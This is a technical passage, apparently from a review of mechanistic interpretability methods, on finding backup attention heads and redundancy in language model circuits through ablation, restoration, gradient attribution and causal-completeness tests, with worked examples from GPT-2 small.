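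LayerNorm's rescaling also adds noise, and holding the original scale fixed throughout the network raised the ROC-AUC to 0.983. Position in the network explains little of the result. Among heads in the last three layers, where all the backups are, the method still reached 0.909, compared with 0.691 for single ablation.

A more serious concern is circularity, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the same three primary heads, which gives an advantage to a method that starts with that removal. Gong and colleagues therefore drew up a second list without removing any heads. They selected heads that attend to the correct name and tend to copy what they attend to. The three with the largest direct contributions were the known primary heads, and Gong and colleagues used five with weak contributions as the dormant group. Conditional co-ablation recovered these five with an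 ROC-AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation. The result therefore doesn't depend on how Wang and colleagues drew up their list, although three of the five heads are on both lists.

### Starting from the wrong heads

The ranking depends strongly on which heads the researcher removes first. The sixteen matched triples described earlier gave an average ROC-AUC of about 0.40 on new prompts, slightly worse than chance. Individual triples varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.13.

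Removing other parts of the same circuit didn't work well either. Removing the heads that steer the primary heads gave 0.688, and removing the circuit's induction heads, which help to continue repeated sequences, gave 0.359. These heads matter for the task, so knowing that a component belongs to the circuit isn't enough to find the backups for a particular job.

### Whether the selected heads carry out the repair

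Agreement with a list doesn't show that the selected heads sustain the behaviour. To test whether they do, Gong and colleagues removed the primary heads and froze eight selected heads at their original outputs, so that these couldn't respond to the removal. The logit difference was 2.29 with only the primary heads removed, and freezing the eight heads lowered it by a further 0.90. The table compares this drop with the results of other ways of choosing eight heads.

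| Heads frozen | Known backups among them | Further fall in the logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| All eight known backups | 8 | 0.57 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 4 | 0.90 |
| Largest effect after the removal | 1 | 0.03 |
| Correlation with the primary heads | 3 | 1.97 |
| Best gradient-based score on the intact model | 0 | 1.36 |
| Random heads | 0.25 on average | 0.27 |

The eight heads chosen by conditional co-ablation clearly contribute to the repair. Only four are on the original list, so some of the others may be backups that Wang and colleagues left out.

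However, the size of the fall in score is not a good measure of how well a method finds backups. The gradient-based selection contains none of the eight known backups, yet freezing it lowers the score more than freezing all eight. Freezing a suppressing head also lowers the score, because the head keeps suppressing the name at full strength when it would otherwise have suppressed it less. When Gong and colleagues selected heads by the change in their direct contribution, they repeatedly picked the suppressing head 10.7, and freezing that selection lowered the score by 1.62. In their later tests of whole circuits, they therefore also check whether a selection has the same effects as the known backups.

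### Results beyond name completion

Evidence from other mechanisms is much weaker. Gong and colleagues tested four primary sets: the heads that write the name, the heads that steer them, induction heads, and heads that detect repeated tokens. They tested each set with three prompt formats, for twelve cases in total. In each case they ranked the remaining heads by conditional co-ablation and compared that ranking with one based on how much performance fell when they froze each head after removing the primary set.

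The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.123 (95% confidence interval 0.047 to 0.201) and was positive in 11 of the 12 cases. It averaged 0.204 for the heads that write the name and 0.193 for induction heads, but only 0.066 for the steering heads and 0.030 for the heads that detect repetition.

Judging by these numbers, the score seems to carry some information about repair in general, but far too little to identify individual backups reliably. The comparison may understate the score's value, because most heads probably respond very little, which makes their order largely noise, and because freezing also counts reduced suppression. That could explain why the correlation is low even for the name-writing heads, where the method recovers the known backups well. But no other circuit in the study has a list of known backups, so there is no comparable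 evidence that the method can find them elsewhere.

### Gradient methods that allow for self-repair

Gradient methods are attractive for large models because one backward pass gives a score to every component. The basic version, attribution patching, estimates the effect of changing an activation from a to a′ as:

Estimated effect = (a′ − a) · gradient of the output score with respect to a

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that a single 1,024-token prompt involves 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. Patching each one separately would take a huge amount of computation.

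Self-repair makes these estimates sensitive to small errors in the gradient. Suppose removing a component has a direct effect of −2.0 and later components restore 1.9, for a total effect of −0.1. If the gradient overestimates the restoration by 5%, it gives 1.995 and a total of −0.005, a twentieth of the true value. The component may then drop off the list of candidates.

Kramár and colleagues address this with GradDrop, part of an improved method called AtP\*. In a model with L layers, GradDrop works as follows:

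1. Choose one layer and set the gradient through its output to zero, which cuts off any compensation that passes through it.
2. Recalculate the scores of all components.
3. Repeat this for every layer.
4. For each component, add up the absolute scores and divide by L − 1.

If the model in the example has 12 layers and the compensation passes through just one of them, cutting that layer gives a score of −2.0. Cutting the component's own layer gives 0, and cutting any of the other ten gives −0.005. The final score is (2.0 + 10 × 0.005)/11, or about 0.19, so the component is visible again.

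GradDrop is therefore useful for finding a primary component whose effect is masked. It can't find a perfectly dormant backup, because it computes all its gradients from the intact model's activations. In the construction above, q stays at 1, so the gradient with respect to b is 0 whichever layer the method cuts. GradDrop was the best of the gradient-based scores that Gong and colleagues calculated on the intact model, but its ROC-AUC was only 0.665.

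Taking the difference between GradDrop scores calculated before and after removing the primary heads raised the ROC-AUC to 0.938. Removing the right components first evidently matters much more than the choice between gradients and ablations. For a model with 32 layers and 1,024 heads, the gradient version takes about 64 backward passes, while ablating each head individually before and after the removal takes about 2,000 forward passes.

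Gradients also did well in a test on eight other models of up to 8 billion parameters. Gong and colleagues removed four induction heads from each model, together with ten more heads chosen by various methods. When conditional co-ablation chose the extra heads, the damage averaged 6.70 times that from ten random extra heads. With ordinary GradDrop, it averaged 6.86 times. One Qwen model, where both ratios were above 22, accounts for much of these averages. The test doesn't show which method finds more backups, because removing a component that was important all along can also cause damage.

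*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) deals with compensation inside a single attention head. A head gives each earlier position a score, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If the weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the positions carry the values 1, 1 and 0, the output is 1. Suppressing the first score moves its weight to the second position, so the output stays at 1. The output changes to 0 only when both scores are suppressed, because the weight then moves to the third position.

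The gradient has the same blind spot. Let s(j) be the weight on position j and g(j) the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. Edin and colleagues show that:

Gradient with respect to score j = s(j) × Σ s(k) × (g(j) − g(k)), summed over all other positions k

If the positions with large weights contribute equally, the differences between them are 0, so only the positions with tiny weights are left in the sum. With weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 and the same three values, the gradient for the first score is 0.49 × 0.02, or about 0.01.

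Their method, GIM, recalculates the softmax at a higher temperature during the backward pass, which makes the weights more even. At a temperature of 2, the weights in this example become about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09, and the same expression gives about 0.04. They chose this correction empirically because it approximated the effect of suppressing several scores together. GIM also treats the LayerNorm scale as fixed and corrects for double counting when two multiplied terms depend on the same input. None of these changes removes a primary head, so we shouldn't expect GIM to reveal a head that becomes active only after a primary head is removed.

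Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that GIM estimated the effects of individual heads less accurately than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. They note that GIM has a different purpose: to find connections that together reproduce a behaviour. The comparison also calls for caution because they judged accuracy by patching one component at a time, and self-repair is one reason the effects measured that way are small. A method that corrects for hidden redundancy should therefore sometimes disagree with single patching. Zhang and Wang's own correction brings gradient estimates much closer to single-patching results, so it would also miss what single patching misses.

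### Deleting the circuit and searching again

Another approach is to delete the circuit and repeat the search on what remains. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, did this in four models with up to 4 billion parameters. They studied how a model predicts a person after "The bridge was inspected by the" and an inanimate cause after "The bridge was flooded by the".

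They ranked the connections between components with a gradient-based search. They then patched connections from a run on the first prompt into a run on the second, and for each model selected the smallest circuit that restored at least 85% of the difference between the two prompts. After they deleted this circuit and searched again, the best new circuit restored less than 0.05% of the difference in every model. When they deleted only the 20 highest-ranked connections, the best new circuit restored between 1.6% and 5.6%.

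Punzo and colleagues take this as evidence that the original connections are necessary. They add that it doesn't rule out diffuse redundancy, since a backup might appear only with a different objective or different data, or might involve many more connections.

The second search adds little to the evidence against a backup that the earlier ablation had already provided. Removing the top 20 connections had reduced the difference to between 1.4% and 5.6% of its original size, so almost no behaviour was left for a new circuit to explain. A backup that could take over under these conditions would have preserved the behaviour.

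This result also can't exclude two kinds of redundancy. First, one of the strongest connections runs from the input to the first MLP layer, and later primary and backup components may both depend on it. Deleting it would then disable both. Second, the circuits are large, with between 1,342 and 16,806 connections, so one circuit could already contain two copies of the same mechanism. Deleting the circuit would remove both copies, and the second search would find nothing.

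Repeating the search after a deletion is more informative when the behaviour survives, as it did when Wang and colleagues removed the primary name-writing heads. The new ranking still mixes backups with components that were important from the start, so the researcher has to compare it with the original.

### Finding a primary set to begin with

The main weakness of conditional co-ablation is that the researcher has to supply the primary set. Gong and colleagues acknowledge this and treat finding the set as a separate problem. The set need not be complete, at least in GPT-2 small. Starting from one of the three primary heads gave an ROC-AUC of 0.94, and starting from two gave 0.97. Including wrong heads did more harm than leaving out correct ones. Adding one head from outside the circuit to the three correct ones lowered the figure to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74.

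GPT-2 small is a favourable case for this search because its primary heads have large direct effects. Together they contribute 2.52 logits in the intact model, compared with 0.57 for all eight backups. Even without a published circuit, a researcher could find the primary heads by looking for a large direct effect paired with a small total effect. But this pattern does not appear if a primary component acts mainly through later components, or if several duplicates feed a step whose output levels off.

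In the network y = max(a, b), neither component stands out by its direct effect or single-ablation effect. A researcher who happened to choose a as the primary set would still find b, because with a removed, the effect of removing b grows from 0 to 1. With three duplicates, y = max(a, b, c), choosing a doesn't reveal the others, because b and c can each produce the output and removing either one alone still has no effect. Adding the highest-ranked component to the set and repeating the search doesn't help, since b and c score no higher than an idle component.

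In a k-of-n scheme, the researcher must remove n − k parts before the method can reveal the rest. If any two of six parts are enough, for example, the researcher must know four of the six in advance. Backups are easier to find in the name-completion circuit because its heads make unequal, partial contributions and the backups respond more strongly as more primary heads are removed.

Trying every head in turn as the primary set is feasible in a small model, but it amounts to testing all pairs and, like that test, can miss redundancy among three or more heads. It would also produce 144 rankings, most of them from the wrong starting point, and some head would come first in each ranking even if none were a backup. The researcher would have to check the leading candidates by joint ablation, with controls for general damage. If a designer had spread a behaviour evenly over many interchangeable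 parts, there might be no leading candidates.

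## Restoring or freezing components instead of only removing them

Most of the searches described so far remove parts from a working model, so they depend on choosing the right primary components or the right combination. A restoration test instead puts one component's original activation back into a corrupted run, where the behaviour is already gone. An active duplicate can't mask the component's effect in this test if the corruption has disabled the duplicate too.

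### What each test finds

Suppose y = max(a, b), and a and b are both 1. Removing a leaves y at 1 because b is still active. If a corrupted input instead sets both to 0, y is 0, and restoring either one alone brings y back to 1. Two tests are therefore enough to find both duplicates, and a third duplicate would need only one more test.

Restoring one component at a time fails when a behaviour needs several at once. Suppose two components output a and b, and y = min(a, b), which is a logical AND for values of 0 and 1. Removing either component takes y to 0. But restoring only one in the corrupted run leaves the other at 0, so y stays at 0.

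Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference between removal and restoration with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, removal tests find both the head and the neuron, while restoration tests find only the neuron. Restoring the head doesn't activate the neuron because "Peace" is still missing, whereas the neuron's original activation already contains the result of every earlier step.

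The table compares the two tests on several small networks. The removal effect is how much the output drops when a component is removed from the original run, and the restoration effect is how much it rises when the component is restored in the corrupted run. All components are inactive in the corrupted run, including the standby, which also needs information from the original input.

| Network | Component tested | Removal effect | Restoration effect | Removal minus restoration |
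|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | a or b | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Minimum | a or b | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Plain sum | a or b | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Standby pair | a, the primary | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Standby pair | b, the dormant backup | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any two of three are enough | any one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A restoration test finds the primary component of the standby pair but misses the backup, b, because b's original activation is 0 and restoring it changes nothing. Mueller recommends also injecting high activations into inactive components, and setting b to 1 would bring the output back. However, the researcher has to know what the backup's active state looks like, and that state may never occur in the intact run. A component that triggers a behaviour when strengthened may also be unable to sustain it alone, as with the refusal directions.

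Both single tests miss the k-of-n scheme in the last row. To detect it, a researcher must restore k parts together or remove n − k + 1 together. Suppose any two of six heads are enough, and the researcher doesn't know which of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small are the six. Restoring every pair takes 10,296 tests, while removing every set of five takes about 481 million. Restoration therefore takes far fewer tests when a few parts out of many are enough.

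A restoration test can also help distinguish a backup from erasure. In the toy network where a later component subtracts whatever the first one wrote, restoring the first has no effect because the later component cancels its output again. Restoring a primary component that has a backup brings the behaviour back. But this comparison only works if the subtracting component operates the same way on the corrupted input.

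### The interaction between a component and the rest of the model

Vaidyanathan and colleagues show how the two tests are related. If Y is the output score, then:

Removal effect = Y(original run) − Y(original run with the component corrupted)

Restoration effect = Y(corrupted run with the component restored) − Y(corrupted run)

Removal effect = restoration effect + interaction

The restoration effect is called the "pure indirect effect". The interaction measures how much the component's effect depends on whether the rest of the model is processing the original or the corrupted input. The removal effect is the sum of the two, which is 1 − 1 = 0 for either component in the maximum and 0 + 1 = 1 for either component in the minimum.

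This interaction has the opposite sign from the one used for joint ablations. Removing both members of the maximum lowers it by 1 more than the two separate removals combined, so the interaction is +1. Restoring both raises it by 1 less than the two separate restorations combined, so the interaction is −1. Redundancy therefore appears as a positive interaction between two removals but a negative interaction between one component and the rest of the model.

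Vaidyanathan and colleagues also derive what determines the size of the interaction:

Interaction = δ(component)ᵀ · H · δ(bypass)

One δ term is the change that the corruption makes to the component's output, and the other is the change it makes to everything that reaches later layers by another route. H is the average second derivative of the score with respect to the residual stream. If the later layers respond linearly, H is zero and the two tests agree. They also agree closely if the two prompts produce nearly the same activations. When the researchers gradually moved six heads of GPT-2 small from their original to their corrupted activations, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

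Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on small transformers that a program called Tracr compiles from code, because the correct circuit is then known. In 99 of 129 compiled models, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction for any component on any pair of inputs. A method can therefore do well on most of these models without being able to handle the interactions found in trained ones.

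However, a zero interaction does not rule out redundancy. In the two-of-three scheme, the output is 1 in the original run and 0 in the corrupted run, with or without any one component. The interaction is therefore (1 − 1) − (0 − 0) = 0, even though redundancy hides all three components from single removals.

### Two rankings of the same heads

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads of several models by each of the two effects and calculated the rank correlation between the two orders. On name completion, using corrupted prompts with three new names, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. On a task where the model must complete a year with a later one, it was 0.10 in GPT-2 XL. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, because many heads have effects close to zero and their order means little. But in GPT-2 small, heads that clearly matter also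 rank very differently by the two effects.

| Head in GPT-2 small | Role | Restoration effect (rank) | Removal effect (rank) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Primary | 2.58 (1) | 0.29 (12) | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | Primary | 1.09 (2) | −0.47 (142) | −1.56 |
| 10.10 | Backup | 0.48 (4) | 0.11 (20) | −0.37 |
| 10.2 | Backup | 0.13 (11) | 0.05 (29) | −0.07 |
| 5.5 | Helps detect the repeated name | 0.02 (19) | 1.08 (2) | +1.06 |
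| 8.6 | Steers the primary heads | −0.02 (133) | 1.21 (1) | +1.24 |

These are rounded averages over 1,000 prompt pairs. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the restoration effect across prompts was larger than its average size.

Ranking heads by removal puts head 9.6 among the three most harmful in the model, even though it is one of the three that write the answer. The four backups that behave most like primary heads rank between 4 and 12 by restoration but between 15 and 128 by removal. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute this to their negative interactions, in which each head adds less when the rest of the circuit is already working on the original prompt.

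However, a negative interaction doesn't identify what compensates for the head. In the joint ablations, three of these four backups mattered about equally with or without the primary heads, so the primary heads can't explain their negative interactions. Head 10.2 became much more important without the primary heads, yet its interaction is close to zero, like the toy standby, which scores zero on both tests. The measure is therefore better at detecting heads whose current contribution is masked than heads that take over only after others are removed.

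The suppressing heads may account for some of the negative interactions. If head 9.9 writes "Mary" in the original run, head 10.7 can attend to "Mary" earlier in the sentence and suppress it. If a researcher restores the same activation in a prompt about three other people, head 10.7 has no earlier "Mary" to attend to, so the prediction would probably not be suppressed. The restoration effect would then exceed the removal effect even without a backup. Freezing the suppressing heads in both tests would measure this contribution.

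Ranking by restoration alone misses a different part of the circuit. Nine heads help to detect which name occurs twice. Ranking by removal puts all nine in the top 26, but ranking by restoration puts only head 5.5 there, in 19th place. Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain that the corrupted prompts contain no repeated name, so these heads have nothing to detect. The steering heads depend on the rest of the prompt in a similar way. Restoring them can still direct the primary heads to a position in the sentence, but the name there is no longer "Mary".

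To find out which components interact, a researcher still has to remove them together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues did this for the early MLP layers on the year task. Removing MLP 1 reduced performance by 0.374, removing MLP 2 reduced it by 0.517, and removing both reduced it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the two separate reductions. Earlier work had described these layers mostly as a chain in which each relies on the ones before it, but this result suggests that the functions of MLP 1 and MLP 2 partly overlap.

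### Choosing the corrupted input

A restoration test for duplicate components needs a corrupted input that turns all of them off. If the output is the maximum of duplicates a and b, and the corruption turns off a but leaves b at 1, the output is still 1 and there is nothing to restore. Partial corruption is harder to notice in a real model, because the score may fall somewhat and make the effect of restoring each component look small.

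Heimersheim and Nanda list several possible corruptions of the sentence "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" changes the correct answer but leaves one name repeated, which is suited to tracing how the model represents the answer. Replacing the names with Alice, Bob and Charlie also removes the repetition, which is better for finding all the relevant components.

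When Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped the names in GPT-2 small's prompts, the correlation between the removal and restoration rankings rose from 0.51 to 0.92. But the removal ranking then left all four of the circuit's induction heads out of the top 26, including head 5.5, which had ranked second with the other corruption. Two tests can agree because both miss the same components, so close agreement on a single type of corruption is weak evidence that a circuit is complete.

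Adding random noise to the input can also distort the results of restoration tests. Zhang and Nanda restored several adjacent MLP layers at a time in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts. With noise, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16. With a real alternative prompt, the highest effect was only a fifth to a half as large. On name completion, noise made head 0.10, which normally helps detect the repeated name, appear harmful. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's internal mechanisms, and they recommend replacing words with similar ones instead.

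Heimersheim and Nanda suggest making small changes to the prompt when exploring, partly because they make restoration tests more sensitive and removal tests less sensitive. To confirm a complete circuit, they recommend prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

### AND, OR and ADDER connections

The two tests miss different structures, so combining them can show how components work together. Chen, Yang and colleagues do this in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* for the connections between components. They distinguish three ways in which a receiving component can depend on its inputs, and call these gates:

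- **AND gate:** the receiver needs all its inputs. Removal finds every connection, but restoration doesn't.
- **OR gate:** any one input is enough. Restoration finds every connection, but removal doesn't.
- **ADDER gate:** each input contributes a share. Both tests find every connection.

The researcher builds one circuit using removal and another using restoration. Connections found only by removal count as AND, those found only by restoration as OR, and those found by both as ADDER.

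A very small network can implement all three gates. Two heads each write 1 into a residual stream that holds a single number, x, so x = 2 when both are active. The next step uses ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with 0:

AND = ReLU(x − 1)

OR = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ADDER = ReLU(x)

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) had already used this OR gate in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* and reported that none of their three search methods identified both inputs. One of these, ACDC, is a greedy search that tests one connection at a time and leaves out any whose removal has little effect. It discards whichever input it tests first, because the other still works, and then keeps the other because the first is gone. Chen and colleagues found that a gradient-based method missed both inputs, because it measures each one while the other is active.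 When they used restoration tests instead, ACDC and the gradient-based method each found both OR inputs but could no longer find both AND inputs.

They then applied the classification to name completion in GPT-2 small. OR gates almost always connected heads with the same role to a common receiver, such as several induction heads to one steering head. AND gates mostly connected heads with different roles. The three primary heads contributed to the output through an ADDER gate, as expected of heads that each add to the same logit. This agreement with the known roles supports the method, although it comes from a single well-studied circuit.

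Combining the tests also made the results more stable. Chen and colleagues ran each search 30 times with different random seeds and counted how many connections differed between the resulting circuits. For circuits of 1,000 connections on name completion, the circuits from removal-only searches differed from one another by about 22 more connections than those from combined searches with ACDC, and by about 90 more with Edge Pruning, which learns which connections to keep. Redundancy is therefore one possible reason why a search repeatedly returns different circuits that work equally well.

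The number of gates of each type is less informative. Chen and colleagues compare circuits of equal size, because otherwise many ADDER connections would appear in only one circuit and be misclassified. But if the two circuits have the same number of connections, the number found only by removal must equal the number found only by restoration, so the method yields equal numbers of AND and OR connections for any model.

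Partial backups also fit the scheme poorly. Suppose a component has a restoration effect of 1.0 but a removal effect of only 0.3, because a backup makes up for the rest. The component counts as ADDER with a threshold of 0.2 and as OR with a threshold of 0.5. If the backup is completely dormant in the original run, neither test includes it, so the primary component appears to be the only input to an OR gate.

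Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit is so far mostly theoretical, since their combined circuits reproduce the model's behaviour about as well as removal-only circuits. One possible use is unlearning, which tries to make a model lose particular knowledge. To disable an OR gate, a developer has to deal with all its inputs, so unlearning based on a removal-only circuit could leave the knowledge intact. *CLUE* (2025) uses the same classification in its unlearning method, and *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) applies it to changes models undergo after their initial training.

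### Freezing possible backups

Gong and colleagues froze heads at their original outputs to measure how much those heads contributed to a repair. Freezing suspected backups can also expose a primary component, because the backups can't respond when the researcher removes it. In the standby pair, freezing holds b at 0, so removing component a stops the behaviour, but in the maximum, freezing holds b at 1, so the output is preserved and the role of component a stays hidden.

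If the researcher removes a component while freezing everything after it, the change in output is the component's direct effect. Freezing only the suspected backups is often more useful, because it also captures the effects of components that act through others. Suppose an early component d supplies a, while its backup b can work without d. Removing d has no effect if all later components are frozen, because a is frozen too. If only b is frozen, removing d turns off a and the output falls to 0.

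Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, makes freezing part of the definition of an actual cause. A set of events is an actual cause of an outcome if:

1. The events and the outcome all happened.
2. There is some set of other variables, possibly empty, such that the outcome would not have happened if the events had been different and those variables had kept their actual values.
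3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

In Halpern's version of the bottle example, Suzy and Billy both throw accurately, but Suzy's rock arrives first. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if hers had not. Since his rock didn't actually hit the bottle, the definition lets us hold that fact fixed. If we then remove Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw is a cause. No choice of facts to hold fixed makes Billy's throw a cause. Likewise, in the standby pair, the primary component is a cause and the dormant backup is not.

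In Halpern's example of duplicates, lightning strikes and someone drops a match, and either would have started the forest fire alone. Removing the lightning while holding the match at its actual value doesn't prevent the fire, since the match was dropped. Only changing both events prevents it, so together they form one cause, and each is only part of it. Applied to the maximum, the definition gives a and b together as the cause.

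Earlier versions of the definition allowed other variables to take values they didn't actually have. We could then suppose that nobody dropped the match, which makes the lightning a cause by itself. This corresponds to removing b before testing a, as in a joint ablation. Freezing and joint ablation therefore test different things about a backup, and only joint ablation reveals active duplicates one at a time.

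Halpern's approach also gives a degree of responsibility. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) applies the formula to the forest fire:

Responsibility = 1 / (number of events in the cause + number of other variables held fixed)

For the fire, this is 1/(2 + 0) = 1/2 for each event. The primary component of the standby pair also gets 1/2, because the cause contains one event and we have to hold one variable fixed. If the behaviour depends directly on a component, that component gets 1. The number therefore reflects how many variables a researcher has to change or freeze to reveal a component, but it can't distinguish a duplicate from a component with a standby.

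The result of freezing can also depend on how the network computes a function. For values of 0 and 1, both of these networks output the maximum of a and b:

First network: y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)

Second network: y = ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a + b − 1)

When a and b are both 1, the neuron in the first network is 0. It stays at 0 when a is removed, so freezing it makes no difference. In the second network, the neurons are 2 and 1. Removing a changes them to 1 and 0, so y stays at 1. But if the researcher freezes the second neuron at 1, removing a lowers y to 1 − 1 = 0, and a looks like a primary component with a backup. Halpern makes a similar point about the forest fire, where adding variables for the mechanism can turn each part of the cause into a cause of its own.

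This result depends on both neurons being equal to 1, which no input to the second network produces. Freezing can create such unnatural states in a language model too. Also, freezing the suppressing heads lowers the score even when there is no backup. A large loss under freezing therefore needs a second check, such as freezing the suspected backups and the suppressing heads separately.

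## Testing a whole claimed circuit under partial removals

Researchers usually look for individual components to support a larger claim, that a particular circuit produces the behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging such a claim when they published the name-completion circuit. They introduced two of them because the backup heads had shown that the simplest criterion is not enough.

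### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let M be the full model and C the claimed circuit. To run C, a researcher runs the model with every component outside C ablated. F is the average score over many prompts, here the logit difference, and C \ K is the circuit without the components in the set K. The criteria are:

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: for every set K of components in C, |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small.
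- Minimality: for every component v in C, there is a set K of other components in C for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

Suppose the model is y = max(a, b), with a = b = 1, and the claimed circuit contains only a. Ablating b leaves y at 1, so the circuit is perfectly faithful. The completeness test removes a set K from both the circuit and the model. If K contains only a, the circuit outputs 0, while the model still has b and outputs 1. The outputs differ by 1, so the circuit is incomplete. A standby pair gives the same numbers.

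A circuit containing both a and b is complete. It is also minimal, even though removing either one alone has no effect. With b in K, removing a as well changes the output from 1 to 0. Under a criterion that allowed only single removals, both duplicates would count as unnecessary.

Comparing the circuit with the model can also reveal redundancy that would otherwise take a large joint ablation to detect. Suppose any two of six heads are enough to perform a task, and the claimed circuit contains exactly two of them. If one of those two is removed from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails but the model can still do the task. This single removal shows that the circuit is missing something, but not which heads.

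The 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues found reproduced 87% of the model's logit difference, scoring within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56. Completeness was harder to establish because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. They tried random subsets, groups of heads with the same role, and sets built by a greedy search that added one component at a time to maximize the gap between the circuit and the model. The first two kinds produced only small gaps. The greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's full score, using sets that mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation.

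The paper also tested a smaller circuit without the backup and suppressing heads. This circuit was more faithful than the 26-head circuit, with a score within 0.1 of the model's. Removing random sets of heads or whole groups easily showed that it was incomplete. But the greedy search found similarly large gaps in both circuits, so including the known backups helped only on the easier completeness tests.

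A large gap can have causes other than a missing backup. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that without the 26 heads, the rest of the model pushes towards the wrong name. If K is the whole circuit, the model without K therefore scores about 1.1 lower than the empty circuit, whereas a missing backup would make it score higher. Taking the absolute value hides this difference, so it helps to report the sign too.

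### How much added heads close the gap

Gong and colleagues tested completeness for one removal, that of the three primary heads, S. They compared how strongly the circuit and the model respond:

Response of C = F(C) − F(C \ S)

D(C) = |response of M − response of C|

They started with a circuit that lacked the backups and added eight heads chosen by various methods. In a separate test, they removed the primary heads and each set of eight from the full model, then compared the result with removing the primary heads and the eight known backups. The last two columns show how much the two results differed, first in logit difference and then in output probabilities.

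| Heads added to the primary circuit | D(C) | Difference in score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.474 | – | – |
| Random heads | 0.499 | 1.24 | 0.47 |
| Documented circuit, including the known backups | 0.300 | 0 | 0 |
| Growth in ablation effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.236 | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Growth measured as a ratio | 0.258 | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| Largest effect after the primary heads are gone | 0.181 | 1.71 | 0.46 |

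Adding the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation halved the gap, while adding random heads didn't reduce it, so the improvement doesn't come just from making the circuit larger. But adding the heads with the largest effects after the removal produced the smallest gap. Only one of those heads is a known backup, and removing them changes the output probabilities in a way that is no more similar to removing the known backups than removing random heads is.

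A small D(C) doesn't establish that a circuit contains the right heads. Suppose the primary heads add 2 to the score and nothing else in the circuit affects it. Removing them lowers the circuit's score from 2 to 0, but lowers the full model's score by only 1. If we add a backup to the circuit that supplies 1 when the primary heads are gone, the circuit's score falls from 2 to 1. If we instead add a suppressing head that cancels half of what the primary heads write, the score falls from 1 to 0. Either addition makes the circuit's drop match the full model's, so D(C) is zero in both cases. The completeness score of Wang and colleagues would distinguish them because it directly compares the scores after the removal.

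Gong and colleagues also describe the score difference of 0.99 as a close match to the known backups. This is hard to accept, because removing only the primary heads already gives an average score about 1.0 away from the score with the known backups removed. The KL divergence is better evidence for their selection. Both comparisons require a list of known backups.

### Worst-case ablation of the remaining parts

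Completeness tests remove parts of the circuit, while a faithfulness test removes everything outside it at once, which can hide parts that cancel each other. Suppose y = a + c − d, where a, c and d all equal 1. A circuit containing only a is faithful, since removing c and d together leaves y at 1. But removing only d raises y to 2, so whether the circuit reproduces the output depends on which parts outside it are removed.

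Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, search for the ablation that does the most damage. They ablate parts of the weights, rather than heads or neurons, in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as a sum of pieces, each the outer product of two vectors, plus a small remainder. A second network estimates each piece's importance at each token position as a number g between 0 and 1. On average, about 205 of the roughly 10,000 pieces in use have an importance above zero at a given position.

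The method then multiplies each piece by a mask:

m = g + (1 − g) × r, where r can be any number from 0 to 1

A piece with g = 1 always stays at full strength, and a piece with g = 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1. If g = 0.6 and r = 0.5, the mask is 0.8. The output should stay nearly the same whatever the values of r. Since nobody can test every combination, Bushnaq and colleagues use random values of r and values that an optimiser adjusts to move the output as far as possible from the original. In the earlier example, the optimiser would keep c and remove d.

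Ordinary faithfulness is too weak a test of a claimed circuit. Someone could invent a separate piece for every training input, make it produce the correct output on that input, and mark it as unimportant on all others. Removing all the unimportant pieces would then give the correct output on every training input, even though the pieces would have nothing to do with how the model works. Removing only some of them would disrupt the output and expose the problem.

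However, an optimiser with complete freedom would also make sound decompositions fail the test. A network can contain more circuits than neurons, and the inactive ones each add a little noise. Suppose 100 inactive circuits each add 0.01 or −0.01 to the output, in equal numbers. Their sum is 0, but removing only the negative ones changes it to 0.5. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore prevent the optimiser from tailoring its masks to a single input. In evaluation, all inputs in a batch share the same values of r, and in training the values carry over from one batch to the next. The noise varies between inputs, so these masks cause damage mainly where the decomposition has a systematic fault.

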